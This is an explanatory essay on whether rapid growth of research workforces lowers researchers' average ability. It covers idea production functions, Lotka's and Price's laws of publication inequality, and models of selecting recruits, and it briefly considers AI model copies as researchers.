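# Quality of marginal entrants when research workforces expand quickly

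## What dilution means when a research workforce grows

When a country, an agency or a scientific field hires many researchers in a short time, some of them are marginal entrants, meaning researchers hired only because the workforce grew. If these entrants are less able than the existing researchers, the average ability of the workforce falls, which is called dilution. Ability here means what a researcher would produce under given conditions, and counts of papers and patents can be a poor guide to it. Economists study dilution because it affects how much a larger research budget buys, and because it may explain part of a long decline in output per researcher. The subject now also includes AI systems, which do research and whose operators can run many copies of one system at once.

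### Marginal and average productivity

Suppose ten people work in a laboratory and each produces four results a year, for a total of forty. The director hires ten more people, who produce two results each, while the original ten still produce four each. The laboratory now produces sixty results a year, so doubling the staff has raised output by 50 per cent.

Average productivity is total output divided by the number of researchers, and it has fallen from four results per head to three. Marginal productivity is the change in total output when one more person joins, which is two for every newcomer. More generally, if a laboratory has n researchers with an average output of a and hires one more who adds m, the new average is (na + m) / (n + 1), which differs from the old one by (m − a) / (n + 1). Whether the average rises or falls therefore depends only on whether m is above or below a. The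 first newcomer in the example lowers the average by 2/11, to about 3.82. If that newcomer had added 3.9 results instead, the average would still have fallen slightly, and if they had added five, it would have risen.

A falling average is therefore compatible with every hire being useful. Total output shrinks only if m is negative, which can happen when a newcomer takes up more of colleagues' time than the new work is worth. If the newcomers are all alike, the average would be 2.2 at a hundred staff and would never drop below two. In practice, a recruiter who keeps hiring may have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The speed of the decline then depends on the differences between researchers, which are very large.

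In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu apply the same condition to a whole economy. They show that as a research sector grows, its average ability falls if the people it draws in are less able than its average researcher. Whether newcomers are in fact less able is an empirical question.

### How far research workforces have grown

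Ekerdt and Wu define researchers as American college graduates who hold science, engineering or related jobs and report research or development as their main activity. By that definition, the number of researchers in the United States rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The demographic figures in the July 2026 supplement to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), imply shares of roughly 0.8 per cent in 1960 and 2.2 per cent in 2021. The share more than doubles in both versions, but its level depends on the method. The survey that identifies researchers began only in 1993, and the two versions fill in the earlier decades differently.

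Dilution depends more on the share of the labour force working in research than on the number of researchers. The number rose sixfold because the labour force grew to about two and a half times its earlier size and the share working in research a little more than doubled. If the spread of ability in the population stayed the same, the larger labour force contained two and a half times as many people at every level of ability, so research could have grown by that much without any loss of quality. Only the growth beyond that forced employers to recruit from a larger share of the population.

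The share of workers in research grew mostly because more people graduated from college. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu (2025) put college graduates at 10.4 per cent of workers in 1960 and 36.9 per cent in 2017, while the fraction of graduates who worked as researchers fell from 5.6 to about 3.7 per cent. So the typical marginal entrant was probably someone who would not have gone to college in 1960, rather than a graduate drawn away from law or management.

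Other rich countries also expanded their research workforces. Ekerdt and Wu report that the number of researchers across 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, doubled between 1980 and 2010. The number of new doctorates awarded each year in OECD countries nearly doubled too, from 140,000 in 1998 to 276,800 in 2017, according to Sarrico (2022) in *The expansion of doctoral education and the changing nature and purpose of the doctorate*. The share of people aged 25 to 64 who hold a doctorate rose from 0.93 to 1.16 per cent in the five years to 2019. Some countries expanded much faster. Sarrico cites US National Science Foundation figures showing that China's annual output of science and engineering doctorates grew by 9.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2018, a more than fivefold increase.

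Research output did not keep up with the number of researchers, at least as measured by total factor productivity (TFP), the measure growth economists use most. TFP is the part of an economy's output that labour and capital do not explain, and economists treat its growth as a rough gauge of new ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) splits long-run growth into the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and finds that the number rose while productivity fell across many industries and products. In the 18 OECD countries, TFP growth stayed near 1 per cent a year until 2000 and then dropped, while the number of researchers doubled. TFP growth per researcher therefore fell to less than half its 1980 level.

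The evidence for dilution depends partly on whether research output is measured in ideas or in economic growth. EIG, an American policy institute, summarizes work by Fort and coauthors that uses more than four decades of data from individual firms. They found that firms were getting, if anything, more ideas per research dollar than before. Economy-wide growth still lags research effort, but by their account a shortage of ideas does not explain why. The rise in ideas per dollar challenges the view that dilution explains slow growth, since weaker researchers should produce fewer ideas for the same spending.

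### The idea production function

Most of this literature works with one equation, which descends from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. An idea production function gives the flow of new ideas from the research labour in use and the stock of ideas that already exists:

new ideas per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas (in practice often measured as total factor productivity, or TFP), and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The argument depends on the two exponents.

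Lambda (λ) measures how much the output of ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces 41 per cent more ideas.

Phi (φ) measures how the existing stock of ideas affects how easily researchers find new ones. Past discoveries make new ones easier when φ is positive, which economists call "standing on the shoulders of giants", and harder when φ is negative, which is usually called "fishing out". If φ is −1, doubling the stock halves the number of new ideas the same team produces in a year.

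A positive φ does not guarantee steady growth. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas, A, has quadrupled. The same team now finds twice as many ideas a year, but because the stock is four times as large, its percentage growth is halved. For this reason many papers, including the survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), write the equation for the growth rate of A and use β, which equals 1 − φ. Growth per researcher declines as A rises whenever β is above zero.

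Estimates of both exponents vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the aggregate economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming λ is 1, and that a revision lowered it to 2.4. These values correspond to a φ of −2.1 and −1.4. An economy that doubles its level of technology would then need between eight and nine times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate if β is 3.1, or a little over five times as many if it is 2.4. Ekerdt and Wu cite a much higher estimate of φ, 0.88, which Peters derived from the forced resettlement of Germans after the Second World War. For λ, the earlier studies collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85, which means that doubling research input would raise the flow of ideas by 7 to 80 per cent.

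The shape of the equation is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes a version in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, with no fishing-out effect. In that version, doubling the number of researchers from 10 to 20 raises growth by 30 per cent, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises growth by under 8 per cent, so no single λ would describe both.

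Ekerdt and Wu measure L as total ability, which is headcount multiplied by average ability, because a headcount alone treats every researcher as the same. Suppose the newcomers in the laboratory produce less only because they are less able. Headcount has doubled and average ability has fallen by a quarter, so total ability is 1.5 times what it was. Output rises by 50 per cent if λ is 1, as before, but by only 36 per cent if λ is 0.75. An economist who saw headcount double and output rise by 36 per cent, and who assumed that average ability was constant, would conclude that λ was 0.44.

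The same mistake can distort φ when the data run over decades. Ekerdt and Wu argue that earlier studies made it by attributing to fishing out what was partly a decline in average ability, which they estimate has fallen by about half since 1960. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of ideas in this model settles at λg / (1 − φ). With λ at 1 and g at 1 per cent a year, a φ of −2 gives long-run growth of 0.33 per cent, and a φ of 0.5 gives 2 per cent. Average ability does not appear in the formula, because this kind of dilution comes from a rising share of researchers in the labour force and stops once the share stops rising. A λ below 1 keeps reducing the return to each added researcher for as long as the number grows, even at a constant share.

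### Four reasons why output lags headcount

The laboratory went from forty results to sixty when its staff doubled. In the previous paragraphs, we assumed that this was because the new recruits were less able, but at least three other explanations fit the same totals.

The newcomers might be as good as the original ten and produce four results each, for eighty in all, but with twenty of those repeating something a colleague has already found. This is duplication, in which people working at the same time do the same or overlapping work. Patent races are the standard example, because several firms run parallel programmes and only one gets the patent. Economists call duplication "stepping on toes" and represent it by a λ below 1.

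Alternatively, all eighty results might be distinct, but the newcomers' share might be worth half as much. A sensible director puts the first ten people on the ten best problems, so the next ten have to work further down the list. A list that is too short for the current staff also lowers λ, so a low λ doesn't prove duplication. Depletion of the list over the years is covered by φ. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model that compares AI research to picking apples from a tree. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built the model. An AI agent picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but cannot reach the rest, so returns to its work then diminish sharply.

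The last possibility is that the laboratory produced eighty good results but the journals had room for only sixty. A fixed number of journal pages or posts limits recorded output however able the newcomers are. The limit on posts is better documented. Sarrico describes universities that can no longer absorb the doctorates they award, so graduates wait in fixed-term postdoctoral jobs or leave, many of them for work that involves no research. The number of doctorates then rises much faster than the amount of research people are in a position to do, so the number of papers per doctorate falls even if every graduate is as able as the last. The idea production function has no term for this, because L is supposed to include only people who are doing research.

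Headcount and total output data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Selecting better recruits does not relieve a crowded field, and coordinating work to avoid duplication does not create more posts.

Copies of an AI model, which are running instances of the same trained system, all have the same ability, so a workforce that grows by copying one model adds no marginal entrants less able than the average. Copying directly prevents only this dilution. It does not in itself stop two copies from working on the same problem, increase the number of problems worth solving, or add journal pages and laboratory places.

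## How unequal researchers' output is

Most of the evidence on how much researchers differ comes from counting publications. The statistician Alfred Lotka made the best-known early count in 1926. He counted the entries for each author whose name began with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*. He then did the same with a history of physics up to 1900 that listed only outstanding contributions. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) gives his totals as 6,891 chemists with 22,934 works and 1,325 physicists with 3,398.

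### Lotka's law

Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². If 100 authors in a field have written one paper each, about 25 have written two, 11 have written three, and one has written ten.

| Papers per author | Number of authors | Papers they wrote in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

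Filling in the rows from six to nine gives 155 authors and 293 papers. About 13 authors (8 per cent) have at least five papers each, and together they wrote 29 per cent of the papers.

Coile (1977) explains in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* that the number of authors in each row is a fraction of the number of one-paper authors, who make up about 60 per cent of all authors. There are a quarter as many authors with two papers, so they are about 15 per cent of the total. Bensman and Smolinsky mistakenly put the figure at 25 per cent.

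Lotka arrived at the law by plotting the share of authors against the number of works, both on logarithmic scales. A power law is a straight line on such a plot, and its steepness is the exponent. He got exponents of 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists after leaving out chemists with more than 30 works and physicists with more than 17, because there were too few of them to give stable results. The omitted chemists had written 17 per cent of all the works. One of them, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had written 346.

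Later tests found different exponents in different fields. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) cites work by Schorr, who proposed an inverse fourth power for library science. With that exponent, for every 100 authors with one paper, there would be only about six with two and one with three. The paper also cites Subramanyam, who argued that computer science follows the inverse square if the data come from a large collection of journals. *Lotka's Law of Scientific Productivity Across the Research Disciplines* (2026), a review of 155 papers, found that authors who tested the law often reported that their data fit it.

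Lotka's exponent describes how many authors have exactly n papers. The tail exponent, alpha, describes the share of authors above a given level and is lower by one, so an inverse-square law corresponds to an alpha of about 1, which is extreme inequality. The last column of the table is 100/n, and its sum grows without limit as rows are added. A field that followed the law indefinitely would therefore have no finite average output, so the law must break down among the most prolific authors.

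### Price's law and measured concentration

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of its authors. Ten authors would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 would do so in a field of 10,000. If this were true, expansion would be an inefficient way to gain highly productive researchers, because a field would have to quadruple its workforce to double the number who write half its papers.

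Mingers and Leydesdorff (2015), in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics*, describe Price's law as a consequence of Lotka's. That is true only if the tail of the distribution is extremely long. Among several thousand authors, the most prolific would need to have written several thousand papers. Output among Lotka's chemists was much less concentrated than Price's law predicts. Under that law, 83 of them would have written half the works, but everyone with more than 30 works wrote a combined 17 per cent, and adding another 83 authors with 30 works each would bring the total to less than 28 per cent. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, derived the exact probability distribution that Price's law implies and found no empirical support for it as a model of publication.

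Recent data from Poland are even further from Price's law. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Time*, followed 152,043 Polish scientists and their 587,558 articles from 1992 to 2021, in 15 fields of science, engineering and medicine. Of the 93,092 scientists active between 2016 and 2021, the top 1 per cent (934 people) produced between 10 and 12 per cent of the output, the same range as in earlier periods. Under Price's law, 305 people would have produced half.

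The top tenth of Polish scientists produced between 44 and 47 per cent of output in every six-year period, with each article weighted by the prestige of its journal. Their share was lowest in mathematics, at 36 to 42 per cent, and highest in pharmacology, at 52 to 62 per cent.

These shares stayed stable while the number of scientists quadrupled, from 23,166 in the first period. Kwiek and Roszka had expected output to become more concentrated. If most of the added scientists had published very little, the top tenth's share should have risen, so its stability is some evidence against there having been many weak entrants. This evidence is limited because the share would also have stayed the same if everyone's output had halved. The sample also leaves out recruits who never published in an indexed journal.

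Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, compared 30 fields worldwide, using 7.7 million articles from 2003 to 2011 by about 9.6 million researchers. They found that the distribution of papers per author had a very similar shape in every field, even though fields differ greatly in how much their members publish. This is compatible with the gap between Polish mathematics and pharmacology, because extreme cases barely affect the study's measure of skewness but strongly affect the output of a top tenth. That effect is greater in a small field, and Polish pharmacology never had more than 535 scientists.

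They also found that the number of papers a researcher writes is uncorrelated with the average number of citations those papers receive, so researchers who write few papers are not especially likely to write unimportant ones.

### Power law or lognormal

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. On Lotka's logarithmic plot, a lognormal bends downwards, while a power law is a straight line. The two can look almost identical for most authors and differ only among the most prolific, of whom there are few. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), an informal review by a careers charity, concluded that the two are statistically hard to tell apart. The online essay *Leaky Pipelines* adds that researchers who report power laws do not always compare them carefully with lognormals, which sometimes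 fit better.

Lotka's own data are evidence against a pure power law. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, used all 6,891 chemists, including those Lotka had left out, and added a term that reduces the predicted number of highly productive authors. This improved the fit by far more than chance would explain. In the fitted formula, the added term removes 16 per cent of the authors that the power term alone would predict at ten papers, and 82 per cent at 100 papers. Smolinsky warns that in a sample this large even small departures from a formula look statistically decisive. He did not test a lognormal distribution.

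According to the science blog Nintil, the physicist William Shockley found a lognormal distribution in 1957 when he counted publications and patents at the Los Alamos and Brookhaven laboratories. The tail therefore seems likely to be thinner than Lotka's law implies. This greatly changes estimates of what the few best researchers contribute, but has much less effect on estimates of what an ordinary recruit adds.

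### Why output is so skewed

A researcher with ten papers need not be ten times as able as a researcher with one, but chance alone cannot produce anything like Lotka's figures. If all 6,891 of his chemists had published at random at the same rate, averaging 3.3 works each, about 14 per cent would have had a single work, compared with the actual 58 per cent. Only three or four chemists would have had more than ten.

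Some of the inequality comes from differences in career stage. Lotka's index covered ten years, so it mixed chemists who worked throughout the decade with others who started or retired during it. Smolinsky suggests that a mixture of career lengths and publication rates could explain Lotka's law. In Poland, members of the top tenth wrote only 23 to 26 per cent of the output of scientists in their first ten years of publishing, but 62 to 70 per cent of the output of those with at least 30 years behind them. Seniority helps people into the top tenth, and a recent recruit may have few papers simply because they have only just started.

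Coauthorship also complicates the counts. Lotka gave all the credit for a joint paper to the senior author, and he noted that totals like Abderhalden's were not really the work of one person. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas gave every coauthor full credit, so a paper by five people counted as five papers. Their results hardly changed when they divided the credit equally instead. Kwiek and Roszka also found similar concentration whether they divided credit or not. So the counting method does not create the skew, although dividing credit equally cannot correct for a laboratory head who signs papers that others wrote.

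A more serious challenge is cumulative advantage, the idea that early success brings the money, posts and reputation that make later success easier. This process can produce Lotka's law among people of identical ability. Suppose each scientist starts with one paper and publishes at a rate proportional to the papers they already have, so that their total grows exponentially over a career. Suppose also that people leave research at a constant rate, so that most careers are short and a few are very long. The share of scientists with more than x papers then falls as x to the power −s/r, where s is the exit rate and r is the growth rate of a scientist's total. If the two rates are equal, the tail exponent is 1, as in Lotka's law. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) gives a derivation of this kind, in which Lotka's law is the limiting form of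 the Yule distribution.

Direct tests, several of which Nintil reviews, have found only modest effects of prestige on citations. Azoulay and colleagues looked at papers scientists had written before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research funder. The award could not have improved those papers, yet they gained about one extra citation on average, and the gain faded over time. Li and colleagues found that Nobel laureates' citations per paper fell by about 11 per cent after the prize before recovering.

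Money may matter more than fame. In a Dutch grant scheme for young scientists, Bol and colleagues found that winners later received three times as much funding as unsuccessful applicants and were twice as likely to become full professors. Nintil objects that the winners already had better records, and that the gap in citations largely disappears among applicants close to the cut-off. Even so, the Dutch result suggests that low-output researchers may produce little partly because they lack support.

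Shockley had a different explanation, in which small differences in talent can produce large differences in output. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, respond to criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If output is the product of these eight abilities, someone who is 50 per cent better at each produces almost 26 times as much. Multiplying many independent factors also tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which fits what Shockley found.

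If Shockley is right, recruits who are only slightly weaker could produce far fewer papers. A recruit who is half as good as a colleague at one step, and equal at the others, would produce half as many. But a collaborator who took over that step could remove the whole difference, so the recruit's output alone would understate how useful they could be.

Lasting differences in talent would also explain why the same people tend to stay at the top. Kwiek and Roszka cite one study in which 66 per cent of the top performers in French physics kept that status over 12 years, and another in which 35 per cent of Italy's top performers did so over ten. Cumulative advantage would also produce this persistence, so these figures are mainly evidence against luck as the explanation. Ability probably differs a great deal, but we cannot tell how much from publication counts alone.

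### What scientists expect to produce

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, infer productivity from what researchers would pay for the means to do more research, rather than from publication counts. Suppose two professors value a result equally, but one would give up $30 of salary for an extra hour of research and the other would give up $300. The second presumably expects to produce ten times as much in that hour.

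Bertolotti and colleagues used a survey in which professors at about 150 major American institutions considered hypothetical trades between salary, research funding and administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. The team then used a model of how professors divide their time to separate productivity from differences in preferences and in access to funding.

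Within broad fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile of productivity is estimated to produce about 52 times as much from the same funding and time as one at the 10th. The ratio falls to about 29 within narrower fields, after controls for other differences. The upper tail of the productivity distribution resembles a power law. Differences in productivity account for roughly half the variance in output between researchers, and the rest comes from other sources, such as unequal funding and time.

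This is closer to a measure of ability than a count of papers is, because it compares people with the same resources. But it relies on professors' beliefs about themselves, inferred from choices that had no consequences for them, so overconfident professors would look more productive than they are. The estimates do correlate with publications, citations and grants, which suggests that the beliefs have some basis. Bertolotti and colleagues regard their figures as plausible upper bounds, and they cannot separate a researcher's fixed capabilities from advantages built up over a career. The sample also includes only people who are already professors, so it leaves out many of the marginal entrants an expansion would bring in.

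The same model implies that allocating existing funding and time better could raise total scientific output by about 160 per cent, again as an upper bound. If so, a weak recruit does harm mainly by taking resources that a more productive colleague would have used.

### The Ortega hypothesis

Even researchers of modest ability would be valuable if leading researchers depended on their work. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought they did, writing that experimental science had progressed "thanks in great part to the work of men astoundingly mediocre" (translation printed by The Spectator, 1972).

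The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972) tested this claim with citations in *The Ortega Hypothesis*. They took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work it cited. By Nintil's account, 60 per cent of the citations went to researchers in the top nine departments, who made up 21 per cent of all physicists, and 70 per cent went to researchers with at least one award, who made up 26 per cent. Less influential papers also relied disproportionately on the elite. The Coles concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work that later discoveries built on, and suggested that physics might train half as many PhDs without slowing down.

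Their figures suggest that ordinary physicists contribute more than that conclusion implies. A physicist in a top department received five to six times as many of these citations as one elsewhere, but physicists elsewhere still received 40 per cent of the total. The Coles replied to this kind of objection that less distinguished scientists are easier to replace. By their reasoning, if three leading researchers between them use papers by only 30 of 100 lesser ones, the other 70 could leave without loss. This assumes that someone can identify the 70 beforehand.

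Critics also questioned what citations measure. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued in 1986 that bibliographies are incomplete, since an author who cites one well-known paper may leave out ten earlier papers it built on. Nintil doubts that complete bibliographies would show less concentration, because the omitted influences may be even more concentrated than the cited ones. Turner and Chubin proposed in 1976 that researchers differ only slightly in talent and that luck decides who becomes eminent. If so, the elite would attract most citations without being much more able.

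In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) repeated the test with almost 870,000 papers from 2003 and 9.8 million of their references. In every field, highly cited papers drew more on earlier highly cited work than other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. To check whether authors were just citing famous papers, Bornmann and colleagues looked separately at references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how influential they would become, and found almost the same pattern.

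That result supports the Coles' description of science more than it supports their advice. Bornmann and colleagues point out that a notable share of the references in top papers were to medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it. Citations also miss much of the technical help that experiments depend on.

One of the Coles later rejected the 1972 advice after studying recruitment directly. In 1985 Cole and Meyer followed physicists who became assistant professors in the United States between 1963 and 1975, as hiring rose and then fell. Of those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45 per cent received no citations in 11 years. Yet the proportion whose work others cited hardly changed between cohorts. If the extra recruits had been much weaker, it should have dropped as hiring increased and recovered as hiring slowed, although a larger field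 also generates more citations, which could hide some decline in quality. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific progress does depend on how many people enter science. Unless departments could have predicted which recruits would go uncited, hiring fewer would also have excluded some of the productive ones.

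## A model of recruiting from the top of the ability distribution downward

The economist Machlup (1962) argued in *The Supply of Inventors and Inventions* that a country has only so many trained people, so beyond some point new recruits to research cannot be as good as the existing staff. He did not try to calculate how much worse they would be. A simple model can calculate this from how unequal ability is among potential recruits and how accurately employers can judge it. Except where a source is named, the formulas and worked figures in this section are original derivations from the model's assumptions, not measurements.

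### Ability with a power-law tail

Suppose M people could become researchers. The least able has an ability of 1, and the share with ability above x is x^−α, where α is the tail exponent. An employer correctly ranks all M people by ability and hires the top N. Each hire's output equals their ability.

Exactly N people are at least as able as the last person hired, so M × x^−α = N. Solving for x gives:

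ability of the last hire = (M/N)^(1/α)

By the same reasoning, the person at rank n has an ability of (M/n)^(1/α). Total output is the sum of these abilities from rank 1 to rank N. If N is large and α is above 1, the sum is close to:

total output = M^(1/α) × N^(1 − 1/α) / (1 − 1/α)

Dividing by N gives the average, which equals the last hire's ability divided by (1 − 1/α). The last hire therefore produces 1 − 1/α times the average, however many people the employer has taken on. Sornette and Zajdenweber use the same property of power laws in *Economic returns of research*, that the mean above any cut-off is proportional to the cut-off. Newman derives an equivalent formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* for the share of wealth that the richest people hold. His exponent, like Lotka's, is one higher than α.

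Suppose an employer recruits from a pool of a million people with α equal to 2. If it hires the best 10,000, the last hire has an ability of 10, the average is 20 and total output is 200,000. If it hires the best 20,000, the last hire has an ability of 7.1, the average is 14.1 and total output is about 283,000, an increase of 41 per cent. With α at 3, abilities are more equal and doubling the staff raises output by 59 per cent.

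| α | Share of all ability held by the best 1% | Last hire's output as a share of the average | Rise in total output when N doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 14% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 26% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 80% | 74% |

The first row is the 80/20 rule, under which 20% of the people hold 80% of the total. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives 1.16 as the corresponding exponent.

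An economist who counted researchers without adjusting for ability would mistake 1 − 1/α for λ, the exponent on research labour in the idea production function. Even if researchers never duplicated each other's work, the model would produce the published estimates of λ, from 0.10 to 0.85, with α between 1.1 and 6.7.

Which row applies to research depends on whether we measure citations or papers. The top slice of a power law is a power law with the same α, so in principle we can estimate the α of the whole pool from the output of working scientists. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that among scientists with long careers, the most cited 1 per cent receive about 7.2 per cent of citations, and the most prolific 1 per cent write 4.0 per cent of papers. These shares correspond to an α of 2.3 for citations and 3.3 for papers, so doubling the workforce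 would raise output by 49 per cent measured in citations or 62 per cent measured in papers. Both shares come from distributions fitted to the data, and including only scientists with long careers removes some of the inequality.

In the Polish data, the top 1 per cent's share of output implies an α just under 2, but the top 10 per cent's share implies about 1.5. A pure power law would give the same α for both, so the tail seems to become thinner towards the top, as a lognormal's does.

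People at the top of a profession can differ very little in ability. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, by Gabaix and Landier, estimates that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive among large American companies with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016 per cent. The top executive still earns over 500 per cent more than the 250th, because a tiny improvement is worth a lot to a very large company. If researchers differed this little, an employer could expand from one researcher to 250 while barely lowering average ability. The result also shows that differences in ability can't be read directly from differences in pay.

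The model adds researchers' abilities together, as if two people with an ability of 5 could replace one with an ability of 10. Machlup thought it would sound preposterous to equate five hours of an ordinary inventor's time with one hour of Edison's, although he accepted such conversions in abstract arguments. He also expected that higher pay would at some point attract mainly assistants, who free up the leading inventors' time. Thousands of hours of such help might add only hundreds of hours of inventive work. The value of a marginal entrant would then depend on whom they assisted, which the model does not account for.

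### Lotka's exponent is an alpha of 1

Lotka's exponent of 2 corresponds to an α of 1 in this model. Someone who mistakenly set α to 2 would predict that doubling the workforce raises output by 41 per cent, far more than the law implies.

When α is 1, the formula for total output divides by zero, so we add up the abilities directly. The person at rank n has ability M/n, and total output is M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N). The sum in brackets grows only with the logarithm of N. It is 7.49 for 1,000 researchers and 8.18 for 2,000, so hiring the second thousand raises output by about 9 per cent. The thousandth hire produces only 13 per cent of the average of the first thousand.

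The 9 per cent figure depends on two strong assumptions: that paper counts measure ability, and that Lotka's law holds up to the top of the distribution. The second fails even for the chemists in Lotka's own data, so the true figure for a doubling is probably well above 9 per cent.

### Lognormal ability and imperfect selection

Suppose instead that ability is lognormal and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. Someone one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is then 2.7 times as able as the median person. Ekerdt and Wu also assume lognormal abilities, though with separate abilities for research and other graduate work.

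Employers cannot see ability directly, so they rank candidates by a score based on degrees, references and early papers. Selection accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between what recruiters can see and later productivity. In this model, it is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of ability. Psychologists call this kind of correlation a validity coefficient. The National Academies' *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* defines it on the assumption that an employer tests a group and then hires without regard to the results. The same condition matters here because ρ has to describe the whole candidate pool, not just the people hired.

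If the employer hires everyone whose score is more than z standard deviations above the mean, the expected output of those hired is:

share of the pool's total ability = Φ(ρσ − z)

where σ is the standard deviation of log ability and Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. Hiring the top 1 per cent means a z of 2.326, and hiring the top 2 per cent means 2.054. With perfect selection and a σ of 1, the top 1 per cent hold Φ(−1.326), or 9.2 per cent, of the pool's total ability, and the top 2 per cent hold 14.6 per cent. Doubling the workforce raises output by 58 per cent.

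When selection is less accurate, the gain from doubling the workforce is larger, but researchers are less able on average. In this table, the average person in the pool has an ability of 1.

| Selection accuracy | Average ability of the first 1% hired | Average ability of the next 1% | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 9.2 | 5.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 77% |
| 0 (random) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

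An employer who hires at random sees no dilution, because new and existing staff are equally able, but both groups are only average. An employer who selects perfectly hires a weaker second group, but that group is still more than five times as able as the average random hire. Low dilution can therefore be a sign of poor selection. With a selection accuracy of 0.5, even the doubled workforce produces only about two thirds as much as a perfectly selected workforce half its size.

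The formula depends only on the product of ρ and σ, so an accuracy of 0.5 with a σ of 1 gives the same 77 per cent as perfect selection with a σ of 0.5. Dilution therefore depends on how much variation in ability recruiters can detect. 80,000 Hours similarly concludes that, in hiring generally, selection matters less in fields where output has thinner tails or is harder to predict.

Halving the accuracy of selection removes more than half of its benefit. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, notes that a correlation directly measures the efficiency of selection if the score and the outcome have similarly shaped distributions and the expected outcome rises in a straight line with the score. Both conditions hold here for the logarithm of ability, so an accuracy of 0.5 gives half the possible improvement in average log ability, but neither holds for ability itself. Among the first 1 per cent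 hired, perfect selection raises average ability from 1 to 9.2, while an accuracy of 0.5 raises it to 3.4, or 29 per cent of the possible gain. This is because the most able people contribute much of the total, and a noisy score misses many of them.

Setting σ to 1 is also an assumption. If productivity is lognormal, the 52-fold and 29-fold gaps that Bertolotti and colleagues estimated correspond to a σ of about 1.5 and 1.3 respectively. Under perfect selection, doubling recruitment from 1 to 2 per cent of the pool would then raise output by 41 and 48 per cent respectively. But those gaps are upper bounds, and they describe people who had already been selected.

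Scientists' recorded output is more unequal than perfect selection from a pool with a σ of 1 would produce. The best tenth of the workforce would produce about 20 per cent of the total under perfect selection, and about a third with a selection accuracy of 0.5, compared with between 44 and 47 per cent in Poland. So selection is probably far from perfect, or ability in the pool is more unequal than assumed, or seniority, money and luck account for much of the inequality in the Polish records. Greater inequality of ability in the pool would imply more dilution than either of the other two explanations.

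Cole and Meyer's *Little science, big science revisited* (1985) provides another test, reporting that the proportion of recruits with cited work stayed roughly constant. Price had argued that the number of high-quality scientists grows more slowly than the total. In the model, if employers select perfectly from a fixed pool, that number stops growing altogether once they have hired everyone above a given standard. The proportion would stay constant if hiring were random, or if the pool of candidates grew and shrank with the number of jobs. One citation is also a low standard, which many weaker recruits might meet.

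The model assumes that a higher score always means a higher expected ability. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, show that this assumption can fail when luck is extreme and lasting. They simulated 50 firms, each with an even chance of high or low skill, whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. In each period they replaced the worst-performing 10 per cent with new firms. When luck followed a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms among the survivors kept rising. When luck had a very long tail and each firm kept its initial luck, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards one half, because the longest survivors were mostly the luckiest. When they redrew luck in every period, selection worked with both distributions.

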